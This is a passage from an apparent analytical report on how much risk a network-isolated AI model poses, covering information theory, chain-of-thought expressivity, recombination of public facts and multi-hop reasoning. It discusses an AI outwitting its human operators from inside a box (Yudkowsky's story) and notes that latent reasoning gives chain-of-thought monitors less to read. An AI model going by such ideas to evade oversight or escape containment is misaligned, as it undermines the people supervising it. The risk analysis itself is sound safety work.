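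The current state of a particular target changes too fast for training to capture. Someone planning to break into a company's server needs to know what software it is running today and whether anyone has fixed the flaw they want to use. Even a model trained on data up to yesterday could not reliably know this, so the model or a person helping it has to check.

The case is less clear for facts that few people have written down. Calderon and colleagues compared facts from the least-visited and most-visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages. Gemini 3 Pro encoded 94.5% of the obscure facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it encoded, it could directly state 63.3% of the obscure ones and 84.6% of the popular ones. For this material, then, obscurity hampers recall more than storage. But even a rarely visited Wikipedia page is public and carefully written, unlike a trick that one technician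 showed another. Smaller models also store far less. Google's Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion.

One OpenAI test comes closer to measuring unwritten knowledge. Its 60 multiple-choice questions cover things people normally learn by contacting a paper's author or trying the procedure. The experts' most common answers were right 80% of the time. GPT-6 Astra scored 63.3% if refusals count as failures and 90% if they count as successes, so it could be somewhat worse or somewhat better than the experts. OpenAI is considering retiring the test because models may have reached its ceiling. Either way, it would be unwise to assume that a fact is safe because it is hard to find.

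These gaps matter far more for some purposes than for others. A model helping to attack a particular organisation loses a lot when it is disconnected, because the organisation's software and staff change from week to week. It loses much less when explaining settled chemistry, which will be the same next year. If isolation removes a fifth of the risk from answers on average (one of the invented figures above), it could remove well over a fifth for the attack and close to none for the chemistry.

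### Whether public knowledge adds any risk

Most of what a model learned in training was on the public web or in books, so one might argue that its knowledge adds no risk, since anyone who wants a dangerous fact can already find it. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* uses similar reasoning in rating Beam's chemical-weapons risk as "Limited", its term for no material change in the threat. One reason it gives is that the model's chemical knowledge is at the level of publicly available science and comparable to that of other open-weight models.

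The argument is right for a single fact that a search engine would return at once. It is much weaker for expert help, which consists largely of choosing the relevant facts, explaining them and working out what has gone wrong. Even with the internet and years of training, the virologists scored less than half as well as the best current models on questions meant to have no answer that a search would turn up. Public access to the underlying science was evidently not enough to produce the answers.

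SecureBio saw the same kind of help in conversation. Three of its biologists spent about 22 hours questioning two pre-release versions of GPT-5.5. When asked how to grow specialised cells from stem cells, a legitimate and difficult technique, the models combined procedures from the literature into clear steps, warned of likely problems and pointed out where the articles disagreed. A patient reader could have found all of those articles, but the models saved the search and much of the work of judging which parts to trust. The models sometimes judged badly themselves. One misread a published paper and kept defending the mistake until a biologist pointed it out, and a beginner might never have noticed it.

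The argument from public knowledge also needs a baseline, and Reflection uses other open-weight models. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to release one more model. It is less reassuring over a long series of releases, because each model can be only slightly more capable than the last while overall capability keeps rising.

The risk from an isolated model's answers depends on what its user could get elsewhere. If she has an equally good open-weight model at home, the isolated model's answers add almost no risk. If the isolated model is much more capable than any public model, she benefits from the difference only if she can act on the answers. In Reflection's small trial with novices, for example, 17 of 20 wrote laboratory plans that scored zero. Stored knowledge therefore matters most in the most capable unreleased models, which developers also have the most reason to isolate.

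## How reasoning can add capability without new information

Everything a sealed model writes comes from its weights, its prompt and any files inside the barrier. The premise that reasoning can turn stored facts into usable capability without a connection therefore looks odd, because it seems to require the model to end up knowing more than it started with. A theorem from information theory, the mathematics of communication that Claude Shannon founded in 1948, seems to rule that out.

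### The data processing inequality

Shannon measured uncertainty by entropy. An outcome with probability P carries log₂(1/P) bits of surprise, and the entropy H is the average surprise over all the outcomes. A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit and a fair eight-sided die has 3. The mutual information between X and W is the amount by which learning X reduces uncertainty about W:

I(X; W) = H(W) − H(W | X)

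Here H(W | X) is the uncertainty about W that remains for someone who has X. Let W be some facts about the outside world, X everything inside the barrier, and Y whatever the system computes from X. According to the data processing inequality:

I(Y; W) ≤ I(X; W)

The inequality covers random processing as well as fixed rules, so a model can't get around it by sampling many different answers. If someone outside tosses a coin after the operators have sealed the machine, nothing inside carries any information about how the coin landed. That would still be true if the model wrote ten million words about the coin.

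The theorem holds for any computation that produces Y from X alone, so a smarter model gains no extra information. If a user types in how the coin landed, that result becomes part of X, and the calculation must be redone.

### The factors of a number

The inequality limits how much information there is, but it doesn't measure the work needed to extract it. For example, the number 8,051 is the product of two primes. In Shannon's terms, anyone who has the number has no uncertainty left about its factors, because no other pair of primes gives the same product. Yet few people could name them on sight. Dividing 8,051 by each prime in turn, starting with 2, gives the answer, 83 × 97, on the 23rd attempt. The divisions add no Shannon information, but the person who does them can now name factors that she couldn't name before.

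A computer can multiply two 300-digit primes in a tiny fraction of a second, but finding them from their product by the same method would take more than 10²⁹⁶ divisions. Much faster methods exist, but RSA, a widely used encryption scheme, relies on the assumption that none of them is practical for numbers this large.

Mathematical proof raises the same puzzle, since a theorem follows from axioms that mathematicians already have. In *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, the computer scientist Aaronson (2026) described how Anthropic and OpenAI released separate proofs of the VP ≠ VNP conjecture on the same day in November 2026. The conjecture concerns the determinant and the permanent, two quantities calculated from a square grid of numbers. A short sequence of additions and multiplications can compute the determinant, and the proofs establish that no short sequence can compute the permanent.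 The question had been open since the 1970s, and answering it required no measurements.

### Information that a limited reasoner can use

Philosophers call a version of this puzzle the problem of logical omniscience. In the standard logic of knowledge, a person knows a statement if it is true in every possible situation that fits her information. If A is true in all those situations and B follows from A, then B is true in all of them too. She therefore knows every consequence of what she knows, including the factors of any number she has read and every theorem that follows from axioms she accepts, but no real person knows all of this. Standard probability theory, on which Shannon's measures rest, makes a similar idealisation by giving every logical truth a probability of 1.

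One way out is to specify what the reasoner is able to do. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, write V for the set of prediction methods available to an observer. They define H_V(Y | X) as the lowest average surprise that any method in V can achieve when it predicts Y from X. The usable information, which they call V-information, is then:

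I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y | nothing) − H_V(Y | X)

V-information equals Shannon's mutual information if V contains every possible method. With a smaller V the two can differ, as Xu and colleagues illustrate with intercepted messages. Suppose an encrypted message means either "attack" or "wait", with equal probability, and the analyst can only read ordinary language. Her uncertainty is 1 bit both before and after she sees the encrypted text, so the V-information is zero. Once a computer has decrypted the text, her uncertainty falls to zero and the V-information rises to 1 bit. An observer with unlimited computing power would have had that bit from the encrypted text alone.

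A chain of thought can do the same job as the decryption. If V contains only what a model can work out in a single pass, writing out some reasoning first can let the model use a prompt it couldn't use before. But no choice of V helps with the coin. Xu and colleagues prove that if X and Y are statistically independent, the V-information is zero for every V.

Computation doesn't always produce something worth having, either. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, separate the structure that a limited observer can learn from what will look like noise to it. They consider every program P that can predict some data X within a time limit, and pick the one that minimises this total:

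(length of P in bits) + (average surprise when P predicts X)

The length of the winning program is the data's epiplexity, short for "epistemic complexity", and the surprise that remains is its time-bounded entropy. A pseudorandom number generator stretches a short random seed into a long string that looks random. That string has very high time-bounded entropy but almost no epiplexity, so there is almost nothing to learn from it.

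Finzi and colleagues also trained language models to predict the state of a row of 64 cells, each on or off, after 48 rounds of a simple updating rule. The models mastered one rule quickly because its pattern was easy, but made no progress on a second. They kept improving on a third as the researchers added computing power, because its patterns were complicated but partly learnable. The three rules were almost equally simple to write down, so no one could have told from a rule's length or the number of rounds which computation was worth studying.

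AlphaZero, DeepMind's game-playing program, is a striking example of learning in a closed system. Given the rules of chess and no human games, it played against itself and became stronger than any person. Everything it learned followed from the rules and the training method, both of which are short to describe, yet its weights came to hold megabytes of information about how to play. Chess is an unusually favourable case, however, because the rules describe the game completely, so the games AlphaZero plays against itself are real chess games. When a model works out how a chemical reaction would go, the result may differ from what happens in a real one. AlphaZero also learned by changing its weights over thousands of hours of computing, while a language model's weights do not normally change as it answers a question.

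### Why it helps to write down the steps

A chain of thought helps partly because of how the models are designed. Nearly all large language models are transformers, which process text in a fixed number of layers. Each layer works on all the tokens in parallel but needs the output of the layer before it. A longer problem gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so a model that answers without a chain of thought can perform only a fixed number of operations in sequence.

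Theorists compare transformers with circuits made of simple logic gates. The class TC⁰ contains the problems that circuits of fixed depth can solve using AND, OR, NOT and majority gates (a majority gate outputs 1 if more than half its inputs are 1). The circuits can get wider as the input length n grows, but no faster than some fixed power of n (polynomial growth). Merrill and Sabharwal (2023), in *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, worked out how the range of problems a transformer can solve depends on the number of tokens it writes before answering.

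| Intermediate tokens | What the transformer can solve |
|---|---|
| None | Only problems in TC⁰ |
| About log n | At most, problems that need only a tiny working memory, of about log n bits |
| About n | Everything a finite-state machine can recognise, and perhaps more, but nothing that needs much more than n² time |
| Any polynomial number | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

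A finite-state machine is a very simple computer that reads its input once and keeps track of only a fixed number of states. A transformer that answers immediately probably cannot simulate even this.

Li, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems*, prove a related result by showing how a transformer can imitate any circuit one gate at a time. Suppose a circuit has two inputs, 0 and 1. Its first gate reverses the first input, and its second gate outputs 1 only if the second input and the first gate's output are both 1. The transformer does this:

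1. It looks up the first input, which is 0, reverses it and writes 1.
2. It looks up the second input and the token it has just written, finds that both are 1, and writes 1.

Working through a circuit with T gates takes T tokens. Each result goes back into the text, so the next pass can start from it and the model doesn't have to fit the whole calculation into one pass. This fits an experiment by Wei and colleagues, in which a model that wrote a row of dots before its answer did no better than one that answered directly. The dots took up as many tokens as the reasoning would have, but they carried no intermediate results.

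Li and colleagues tested the idea by training small transformers from scratch. One task was like following five cups through a long series of shuffles. Without intermediate steps, accuracy mostly stayed around 20%, no better than picking a cup at random. Models that learned to write the arrangement after each shuffle could solve it. Because their training data included all the intermediate arrangements, the researchers checked whether this extra information alone could explain the improvement. They trained other models to predict the same arrangements without feeding them back in as text, and those models did much worse. The researchers scored the models that wrote out their steps by supplying the correct earlier steps and measuring how often a model predicted every step correctly. They consider this slightly harder than letting a model write its own steps and checking only the final answer,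 because a model can occasionally reach the right answer through a wrong step.

### What the theorems assume

The gap between answering at once and reasoning first depends on an unproved conjecture that TC⁰ doesn't contain every problem solvable in polynomial time. *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, a survey by Kolaitis and Sengupta from August 2026, lists the question as open, though theorists believe the conjecture is true. If it were false, a chain of thought of polynomial length would add nothing to what a suitably built transformer could do in one pass.

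The mathematical transformers also differ from commercial ones. Merrill and Sabharwal use an idealised form of attention, the operation by which a transformer looks up earlier tokens, and slightly change how the network rescales its numbers. Their transformer can use more digits of precision as the text gets longer. Li and colleagues keep the precision fixed but allow a different network for each length of input. Both sets of results describe inputs that grow without limit, so they don't rule out a real model with many layers solving short problems without writing out intermediate steps.

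More importantly, as Merrill and Sabharwal point out, proving that suitable weights exist does not prove that training will find them. The limits apply to trained models more reliably than the abilities do, because training cannot produce a transformer that does something no transformer of that kind can do. Experiments are needed to show how well an actual model uses its extra steps. *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (Ellis-Mohr, Nayak and Varshney, 2025) models reasoning as a partly random path through skills learned in training. In this model, a long chain of reasoning would be of little use to a model that lacked the necessary skills.

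Polynomial growth can also require a lot of computation. For an input of 1,000 tokens, n³ steps means writing a billion tokens. These results also don't show that a model could factor a 600-digit number, because that depends on whether a fast enough method exists.

The theorems apply to problems whose input contains everything needed for the answer. With enough time and electricity, an isolated machine can do as well on these problems as a networked one.

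### "That Alien Message"

The best-known argument that isolated minds could learn a great deal about the outside comes from Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* (2008). In the story, the average IQ on Earth is 140 on our scale. The stars begin to change brightness in a pattern that people recognise as a binary message. The message is short, but the whole civilisation studies it for years. People eventually work out that their world is a simulation run by much slower beings, and they learn enough about those beings and their physics to outwit them. The people stand for an AI in a box, and the slow beings for its human operators.

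Yudkowsky also wrote that a superintelligence with a webcam would think of general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity, by the third video frame of a falling apple. In his account, general relativity would be only one hypothesis under consideration, perhaps a less likely one than Newton's theory.

A reply on the forum LessWrong, *Could a superintelligence deduce general relativity from a falling apple?*, examines this passage. The main difficulty is that many hypotheses fit the same few frames. Three frames give three heights, and a curve with constant acceleration passes exactly through any three heights, so the frames can't even test whether the acceleration is constant. The choice between Newton and Einstein is far harder. For an apple on Earth their predictions differ by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The rule for updating on evidence makes the problem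 plain:

odds after the frames = odds before × (probability of the frames under Einstein ÷ probability under Newton)

If both theories predict the frames equally well, the fraction is 1 and the odds don't change. Newton's theory is simpler to write down, so it starts with the higher odds.

Defenders of the claim reply that a video frame contains much more than an apple's position. A few images hold megabytes of data, while a program that simulates general relativity might take only a few hundred lines, and few programs that short could reproduce the images. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks three frames contain almost no information. But most of that data describes the room and the light, and extra data can help choose between two theories only where their predictions differ.

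Yudkowsky's claim is reasonable for inventing theories but weak for choosing between them. Riemann worked out the geometry behind general relativity decades before Einstein used it, and a powerful enough reasoner could do the same behind an air gap. But confirming general relativity took observations of planets and starlight. A present-day language model is better placed than the minds in the story, because its training data includes those observations and the textbooks that explain them. Where nobody has yet made the relevant observation, the model, like the superintelligence with the webcam, can propose theories but can't confirm which is correct.

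### Systems that nobody can predict for long

Some systems are unpredictable even when the theory is known exactly. In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) consider a mind with unlimited computing power that is still bound by the laws of physics. They argue that chaos, the rapid growth of tiny differences in a system's starting conditions, limits what such a mind could predict, because it can never measure those conditions perfectly.

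In pinball, the uncertainty about the ball's position grows about fivefold each time the ball hits a disk. An error the width of an atom, about 10⁻¹⁰ metres, would therefore grow to more than a centimetre after 12 collisions (5¹² is about 244 million). Measuring the starting position a thousand times more precisely would extend the prediction by only about four collisions. Once the physics is right, further reasoning about the original measurement would not extend it at all.

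*Chaos alone is no bar to superintelligence* accepts that such limits exist, and gives the weather more than two weeks ahead as another example, but denies that they would stop a superintelligent AI from outsmarting people. One good reason, given by a commenter in the LessWrong discussion of *Superintelligence is not omniscience*, is that people would ask such a system for plans that don't depend on predicting the unpredictable. A thermostat, for example, keeps a room warm by measuring the temperature and correcting it, without forecasting the weather.

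This reply is persuasive about AI in general but less so about an isolated system, because a thermostat is useless without a thermometer. A sealed model can't take readings itself, but it can write instructions such as "if the temperature goes above this, do that" and leave the measuring to whoever carries them out. The quality of the plan then depends partly on whether the model has thought of the situations that arise.

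### Questions that need a new observation

A question is derivable if its answer follows from what is already inside the barrier. Otherwise it is observational, which means its answer could differ between two possible worlds that both fit everything in the model's weights, files and prompt. No amount of reasoning will settle an observational question.

The factors of 8,051 are derivable, and so is whether a program on the disk will crash on a given input. The result of running the program is already implicit in the code and the way the machine works, even if running it may feel like an observation. The same is true of a compiler error on line 40. This is why a sealed computer with a few local tools can be a productive place to write software. Which version of that software a particular company is running today is observational, and the model can only make an informed guess.

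Many scientific questions fall between those that reasoning alone can answer and those that need new observations. The laws of quantum mechanics fix many properties of a new molecule, so they can in principle be calculated, but an exact calculation often takes so much computing that chemists make the molecule and measure it instead. A faster computer or a better approximation can make such a calculation practical. A sealed system will therefore be able to answer more of these questions as AI improves, though it will still need outside information to answer the one about the coin.

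The premise that reasoning can build capability without a connection is therefore strong for questions the model can answer by derivation, but for questions that need observation, it depends on the user. Network isolation removes the system's own access to the world, but the user can still run tests and type in the results. Reasoning can also reduce the number of tests needed. Suppose an experiment has failed for one of 1,000 equally likely reasons. Checking them one at a time would take about 500 tests on average. If the model can design tests that each rule out half of the remaining reasons, ten are enough, because 2¹⁰ is 1,024. Real experiments rarely divide the possibilities so neatly, and each may take days, so laboratory work will still take up much of the time.

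## Combining known facts into new conclusions

Recombination means joining known facts into a conclusion that no single source states. A doctor who wonders whether a food might relieve a disease can look for an article that says so, which is recall, or run a trial, which is an experiment and adds a new observation. She can also try to work out the answer from articles about other things, which is recombination. A sealed model cannot run experiments, and recall gives its user only what somebody else has already worked out. If it is to offer anything new about medicine or chemistry, most of that will have to come from recombination.

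### Fish oil and Raynaud's syndrome

The standard example is much older than language models. In 1986 Don Swanson, a mathematician and information scientist with no medical practice, linked fish oil to Raynaud's syndrome by reading published research. In people with the syndrome, blood stops flowing properly to the fingers and toes in the cold. *Conceptual biology, hypothesis discovery, and text mining* traces the phrase "undiscovered public knowledge" to Swanson, who used it for published knowledge that goes unnoticed because its parts lie in separate fields whose researchers don't know of one another's work.

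Swanson's scheme has three parts. C is the disease, A is the possible remedy, and B is whatever connects them. *EpiphaNet* describes the Raynaud's case roughly like this:

1. A few reports on Raynaud's patients mentioned that their blood was thicker than normal and their red cells less flexible. This connects B to C.
2. Other articles, with no mention of Raynaud's in their titles, reported that fish oil in the diet makes blood thinner and red cells more flexible. This connects A to B.
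3. Fish oil might therefore relieve Raynaud's syndrome, which connects A to C.

*A systematic review on literature-based discovery workflow* gives another B, platelet clumping. The patients' platelets, the cell fragments that help blood clot, tended to clump together, and a fatty acid in fish oil reduces this clumping.

Step 3 is only a hypothesis. *MKEM*, which describes a later computer method for finding such links, notes that they still need validation. Validating a remedy means giving it to patients. Swanson later linked magnesium to migraine in the same way. Another of his findings concerned viruses as weapons, so the worry that harmless articles might add up to something dangerous did not begin with AI.

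### The Nth Country Experiment

In the 1960s Lawrence Livermore, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, tested how far skilled people could get with a whole library, rather than the handful of articles that Swanson combined. The aim was to find out whether a country without access to secrets could design a nuclear weapon. The National Security Archive (2025), which publishes declassified government records, has reconstructed the experiment.

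In the spring of 1964 the laboratory chose two physicists with new doctorates, David Dobson and David Pipkorn. Robert Selden joined them in 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year. They could use the laboratory's computers for calculations and read anything in the open literature, but not classified information. Few sandboxes restrict hints as strictly as this experiment did. The physicists could communicate with their supervising committee only in writing, because they might have learned from a raised eyebrow whether they were on the right track.

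The laboratory had planned on one year, but the work took three. Dobson and Selden did not learn whether their design was any good until after their final briefing at Livermore, when James Frank, a veteran weapons designer there, told them it would have worked.

Frank doubted that just any three physicists could have done it, since these three were in the top quarter of Americans with physics doctorates. Unlike the wartime scientists at Los Alamos, they also knew from the start that such a weapon was possible, and they had two decades of later publications to draw on. A language model trained on today's literature has the same benefit of hindsight. The physicists produced a design on paper, and a country would still have needed the materials and factories to build it.

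### Guarding facts one at a time

The physicists worked only from public sources, yet under American law their design was secret as soon as they created it, a status officials call "born classified". When the government released the reports decades later, it also blacked out the list of publications the physicists had used. Anyone could have read those publications in a library, but a reader could have learned from the list which ones to combine.

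It is much harder to suppress a conclusion that people can draw by combining facts than to suppress a single fact. Suppose that in 1985 a censor had wanted to keep people from learning that fish oil might help with Raynaud's syndrome. No article contained that claim, so there was nothing to delete. The censor could have suppressed research on thick blood, which would have done some harm to the rest of medicine, but people could still have reached the conclusion from research on platelets. To block the conclusion, he would have had to block every line of reasoning that led to it, including any he hadn't thought of. A filter that checks a chatbot's answers one by one has a similar weakness, because a user can ask about fish oil one day and blood the next.

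A model's ability to combine known facts is also a problem for developers who filter hazardous documents out of its training data. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) tested whether a model could infer a fact that its training documents never state. They further trained OpenAI's GPT-3.5 on thousands of statements about the distance between known cities and places with labels such as "City 50337". One statement gave the distance from City 50337 to Sydney as 16,900 km. No document named the place, and every known city in the data was at least 2,000 km from it. Afterwards, the model could often say that City 50337 was Paris and answer questions about its country and food, without writing out any reasoning.

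The model seems to have combined the distance statements during training. When Treutlein and colleagues instead put up to 200 of them in the prompt and asked for an immediate answer, GPT-3.5 essentially failed. If a model can work out a deleted fact during training, the fact is in its weights before anyone isolates the machine.

The experiment made this unusually easy, however, because the model saw about 5,000 statements about each hidden city, all in the same form. Hints about a dangerous procedure would be scattered among billions of unrelated documents. The model also struggled with some problems that looked simpler, such as identifying certain mathematical functions from examples. Treutlein and colleagues left open how far the ability extends to more complicated facts. Planting false documents among the true ones may not hide a fact. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) summarises experiments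 in which models absorbed more from reliable sources than from unreliable ones when other training examples agreed with the reliable ones.

### Joining facts without writing anything down

Models can also combine facts while they answer. Researchers often test this with two-hop questions, which need two facts, one after the other. To say where Russ's spouse was born, a model has to recall that Russ is married to Hay and then that Hay was born in the town of Showing. Hay is the "bridge" between the two facts, like Swanson's B.

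In early tests, models combined facts poorly unless they wrote out their steps. For part of *Physics of Language Models* in 2023, Allen-Zhu and Li trained small models on invented biographies of 100,000 people. The models could then name the subject that almost any of these people had studied. The researchers ranked the 100 subjects and asked which of two people had studied the higher-ranked one. After practice on 50,000 people, a model that answered immediately was right 53.9% of the time, barely better than guessing, while one that first wrote down the two subjects was right 99.6% of the time. The models could also almost never name a person from her birth date, even when given her university and employer as well, though they could state the date when given her name.

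The Russ and Hay example comes from *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning* (2024), in which Balesni, Korbak and Evans taught four models, including GPT-4o, 693 invented pairs of facts about marriages and birthplaces. For 450 of the pairs, they also gave the models a practice question that required combining the two facts, along with its answer. On the other 243, the models recalled the single facts almost perfectly and usually combined them correctly when they wrote out their reasoning, but did no better than chance when they answered without it.

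Balesni and colleagues found that this limitation depended on how the model had learned the facts. Accuracy rose above chance when both facts appeared in the same training document or in the prompt, and also when only one of the facts was invented. For example, a model that had learned a fictional person's favourite programming language could sometimes name the real creator of that language. Across 17 such sets of facts, the model answered about 20% of two-hop questions correctly without writing anything first.

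More recent work helps explain these failures. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Knowing Both Hops Is Not Enough*, trained a small transformer from scratch on artificial facts. Its lower layers found the bridge correctly. Its upper layers had mostly learned to turn whatever reached them into an answer, so they could not use the bridge to look up a second fact unless that fact had already appeared in two-hop training examples. Feeding the layers' output back through the same layers largely fixed this. Shi (2026), in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them*, gave a small open-weight model, Qwen2.5-7B, altered facts such as a new nationality for a real person. After ordinary training, the model answered 30% of the two-hop questions that depended on the altered facts, compared with 54% for the same chains of original facts. The 30% rose to 71% with a training method that made the model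 represent the new country as it would when reading the country's name. The model could already do the reasoning, and it failed because of how ordinary training had stored the new facts.

Current models are also much better at combining facts they learned in ordinary training. *Recent LLMs can do 2-hop and 3-hop latent no-CoT reasoning* (Greenblatt, 2026) tested models on questions such as which element has an atomic number equal to the age at which Tesla died. The questions combined facts that were unlikely to appear together in training data, and the models had to answer immediately.

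| Model | Two hops | Three hops |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 9.7% | 3.9% |
| Claude Opus 4 | 31% | 7% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 60% | 34% |

No model did much better than chance on four hops. Greenblatt obtained the scores for Opus 4 and Gemini by adding filler, a count from 1 to 300, after the question. The filler contains no information about the answer, but it raised Gemini's two-hop score from 46% to 60%. Another kind of filler, a row of dots, had not helped the older model that Wei and colleagues tested. Gemini's figures are less certain than the others because users can't switch off its reasoning. Greenblatt used a workaround and marked any answer that came back with visible reasoning as wrong.

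GPT-6 Astra goes further. In *GPT-6 Astra can do a lot of multi-hop reasoning*, Subramani compared it with GPT-5.6 Sol on 24 questions he wrote, running each at least 20 times. In one group, each question identifies a capital city in a different way. The model must then find the inventor the city's airport is named after, count the letters in his surname and name the element with that atomic number.

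| How the question identifies the capital | GPT-6 Astra | GPT-5.6 Sol |
|---|---|---|
| By name, as Belgrade | 100% | 30% |
| As the last capital downstream on the Danube | 70% | 0% |
| By the longest river through Ulm | 62% | 4% |
| By the longest river through Einstein's birthplace | 20% | 0% |

Einstein's birthplace is well known, so the last drop probably comes more from the length of the chain than from gaps in Astra's knowledge. Subramani estimates Astra's limit at four or five hops and Sol's at two or three, though the test is small and informal. He suspects that Astra does better because its design passes text through some layers more than once, much like the fix that worked for Zhang and colleagues. OpenAI attributes the improvement to the model's greater general ability.

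Longer chains of reasoning may still take much more training data to learn when the model doesn't write out the steps. Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, found that the data a small model needed grew exponentially with the number of hops. Success also depends on what links the facts. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, the best models combined 80% of the pairs of facts linked by a country, but only 5% of those linked by a year.

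These limits give little protection against a person misusing a sealed model, because the model can normally write out as many steps as needed. Silent reasoning matters more to people who read a model's chain of thought for signs of trouble, because a model that can combine five facts without writing out the steps gives them less to read.

A larger difference between two-hop questions and Swanson's discovery is who chooses which facts to join. Someone who asks where Russ's spouse was born has already chosen them, but nobody had asked Swanson about fish oil, so he had to choose the facts himself.

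### Fifty million pairs

The number of possible combinations grows much faster than the number of facts. With 10,000 facts, the number of pairs is:

10,000 × 9,999 ÷ 2 = 49,995,000

A set of 10,000 facts contains about 50 million pairs and 167 billion groups of three. A person who spent one minute on each pair, without sleeping, would need 95 years to get through all the pairs.

A computer could list all the pairs in seconds, but something would still have to judge which ones matter. Suppose 100 of the 50 million matter and a model judges any given pair correctly 99% of the time. It would find 99 of the 100, but it would also flag about 500,000 pairs that don't matter. Only about one in 5,000 flagged pairs would matter, and testing them all by experiment would take longer than most research careers.

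Researchers got a similar result when they tried to recover Swanson's discoveries by computer. *Extending the mutual information measure to rank inferred literature relationships* started from Raynaud's syndrome and ranked everything indirectly connected to it. Fish oil came 1,025th by number of shared connections and 1,512th by a more elaborate statistical measure. For migraine, magnesium came 166th and 458th. A laboratory working down either Raynaud's list would have tested more than a thousand other candidates before fish oil. Some of those may also have been useful, so the ranks don't prove that the method was bad.

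Swanson's search was probably much smaller. According to the same paper, he did not use open discovery, which starts from the disease alone and looks for any remedy. In closed discovery, the researcher already suspects that two things are connected and looks for what links them. This requires a good hunch, and it is hard to say where hunches come from, but it removes nearly all the pairs from the search.

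A person with a harmful aim has far fewer combinations to consider. Ten thousand facts form about 50 million pairs, but if the aim fixes one fact, only 9,999 pairs remain. The Livermore physicists, for example, knew what they were trying to design before they started reading. A model also has an advantage over the older ranking programs because it can evaluate what a connection means, while they mostly counted shared terms. The risk from recombination is therefore greater when a knowledgeable user has a definite goal than when someone asks a model to look for anything dangerous.

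### A plausible chain that is false

If Hay is Russ's spouse and Hay was born in Showing, then Russ's spouse must have been born in Showing. Swanson's conclusion, by contrast, could have been false even if both of his facts were true.

Statistics makes the gap precise. A correlation measures how closely two quantities move together, from −1 (in opposite directions) to 1 (in perfect step). If A and B have correlation r₁, and B and C have correlation r₂, the lowest possible correlation between A and C is:

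r₁r₂ − √((1 − r₁²)(1 − r₂²))

If both correlations with B are 0.7, which is high for medicine, the lowest possible correlation between A and C is 0.49 − 0.51, or −0.02, so A could have no connection with C. If both are 0.5, the lowest is −0.5, so A and C could move in opposite directions even though each tends to rise with B.

In a well-known case from cardiology, doctors in the 1980s knew that people who had frequent extra heartbeats after a heart attack were more likely to die, and that certain drugs suppressed extra heartbeats. Many prescribed the drugs, expecting to save lives. The Cardiac Arrhythmia Suppression Trial, a large American study, compared the drugs with a placebo. In 1989 its organisers stopped giving two of them because patients taking them were dying at a higher rate than those on the placebo.

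Suppose someone had sealed a capable AI system in 1985 with all the medical literature of the time and asked it about these drugs. It would have had both facts, and the conclusion would have looked at least as good as Swanson's. But doctors already knew that drugs of this type could sometimes disturb the heart's rhythm, and the system might have reasoned from that to the opposite conclusion. It could also have lowered its confidence because promising treatments often fail in trials.

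But the system could not have determined whether the drugs prevented more deaths than they caused, because that required an observation nobody had yet made. More reasoning could have exposed the conflict between the two chains, but only a trial on patients could show which effect was larger.

Conclusions drawn by combining known facts are more trustworthy where exact laws cover the whole problem. Dobson and Selden judged their design credible without a test, and Frank's verdict supported them, but they thought a more advanced kind of weapon would need testing. In biology, a drug can have effects that the facts that suggested it don't reveal. A sealed model could still give its user a short list of good candidates, but a user who could not test them would not know which would turn out like fish oil and which like the heart drug.

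## What reflection and more computing at answer time add

A sealed system cannot collect new facts, but it can use more computing to work on the ones it has. The simplest way is to let a single attempt run longer, so that the model writes a longer chain of thought or, if it has tools, uses them for more rounds. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so on a very long task the scaffolding replaces the older part of the record with a summary that the model writes.

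An operator can also run the same task many times from scratch. The attempts will differ because the model picks each token partly by chance. With enough hardware they can run in parallel, but a person or a program then has to choose among the answers. Reflection can also be a separate step, in which the operator gives the model its finished answer and asks it to find and fix the mistakes.

Reflection and extra computing at answer time don't need a network. How much they add depends largely on whether there is a way to check answers inside the isolated environment.

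### One success in a hundred

Suppose a model has a probability p of solving a problem on any one attempt. It fails with probability 1 − p, and k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)ᵏ. The chance that at least one succeeds, which researchers call coverage, is therefore:

coverage = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

If each attempt independently has a 1% chance of success, the chance that 100 attempts all fail is about 37%, so coverage, the chance that at least one succeeds, is about 63%. With 300 attempts, coverage is about 95%.

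Coverage means only that at least one of the answers is right. A person who can't recognise the right answer and picks one of the 100 at random will be right 1% of the time, the same as if the model had answered once. She needs a verifier, which is anything that can tell a right answer from a wrong one, such as a test program, a proof checker or a laboratory experiment. With a perfect verifier, she would get a right answer from the 100 attempts 63% of the time.

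Some problems are much harder than others, so *When RLVR Shrinks the Reasoning Boundary* (2026) applies the formula to each problem separately and then averages the results. This can change the answer greatly. If a model has a 2% chance of success per attempt on half the problems and no chance on the rest, its average p is 1%, but its coverage after 100 attempts is 43% and can never exceed 50%. According to the paper, training can also raise a model's success rate on the first attempt while lowering its coverage over 256 attempts.

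Voting among a model's answers can replace a verifier if the model gives the right answer more often than any other. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, found that GPT-3.5 solved 76.7% of a set of school maths problems in one attempt, and 88.2% when they took the most common of nine answers. Voting is much less useful on hard problems, because a right answer that appears only once in a hundred attempts will lose to any mistake the model makes twice.

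In *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), coverage climbed above 95% as the number of attempts grew, but voting and two methods that used a trained scoring model stopped improving at around 100 attempts. *Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (2026) found the same gap on a hard set of geometry problems. Going from 8 to 16 attempts raised coverage from 60% to 69%, while the accuracy of answers selected with a trained verifier's help stayed at about 38%.

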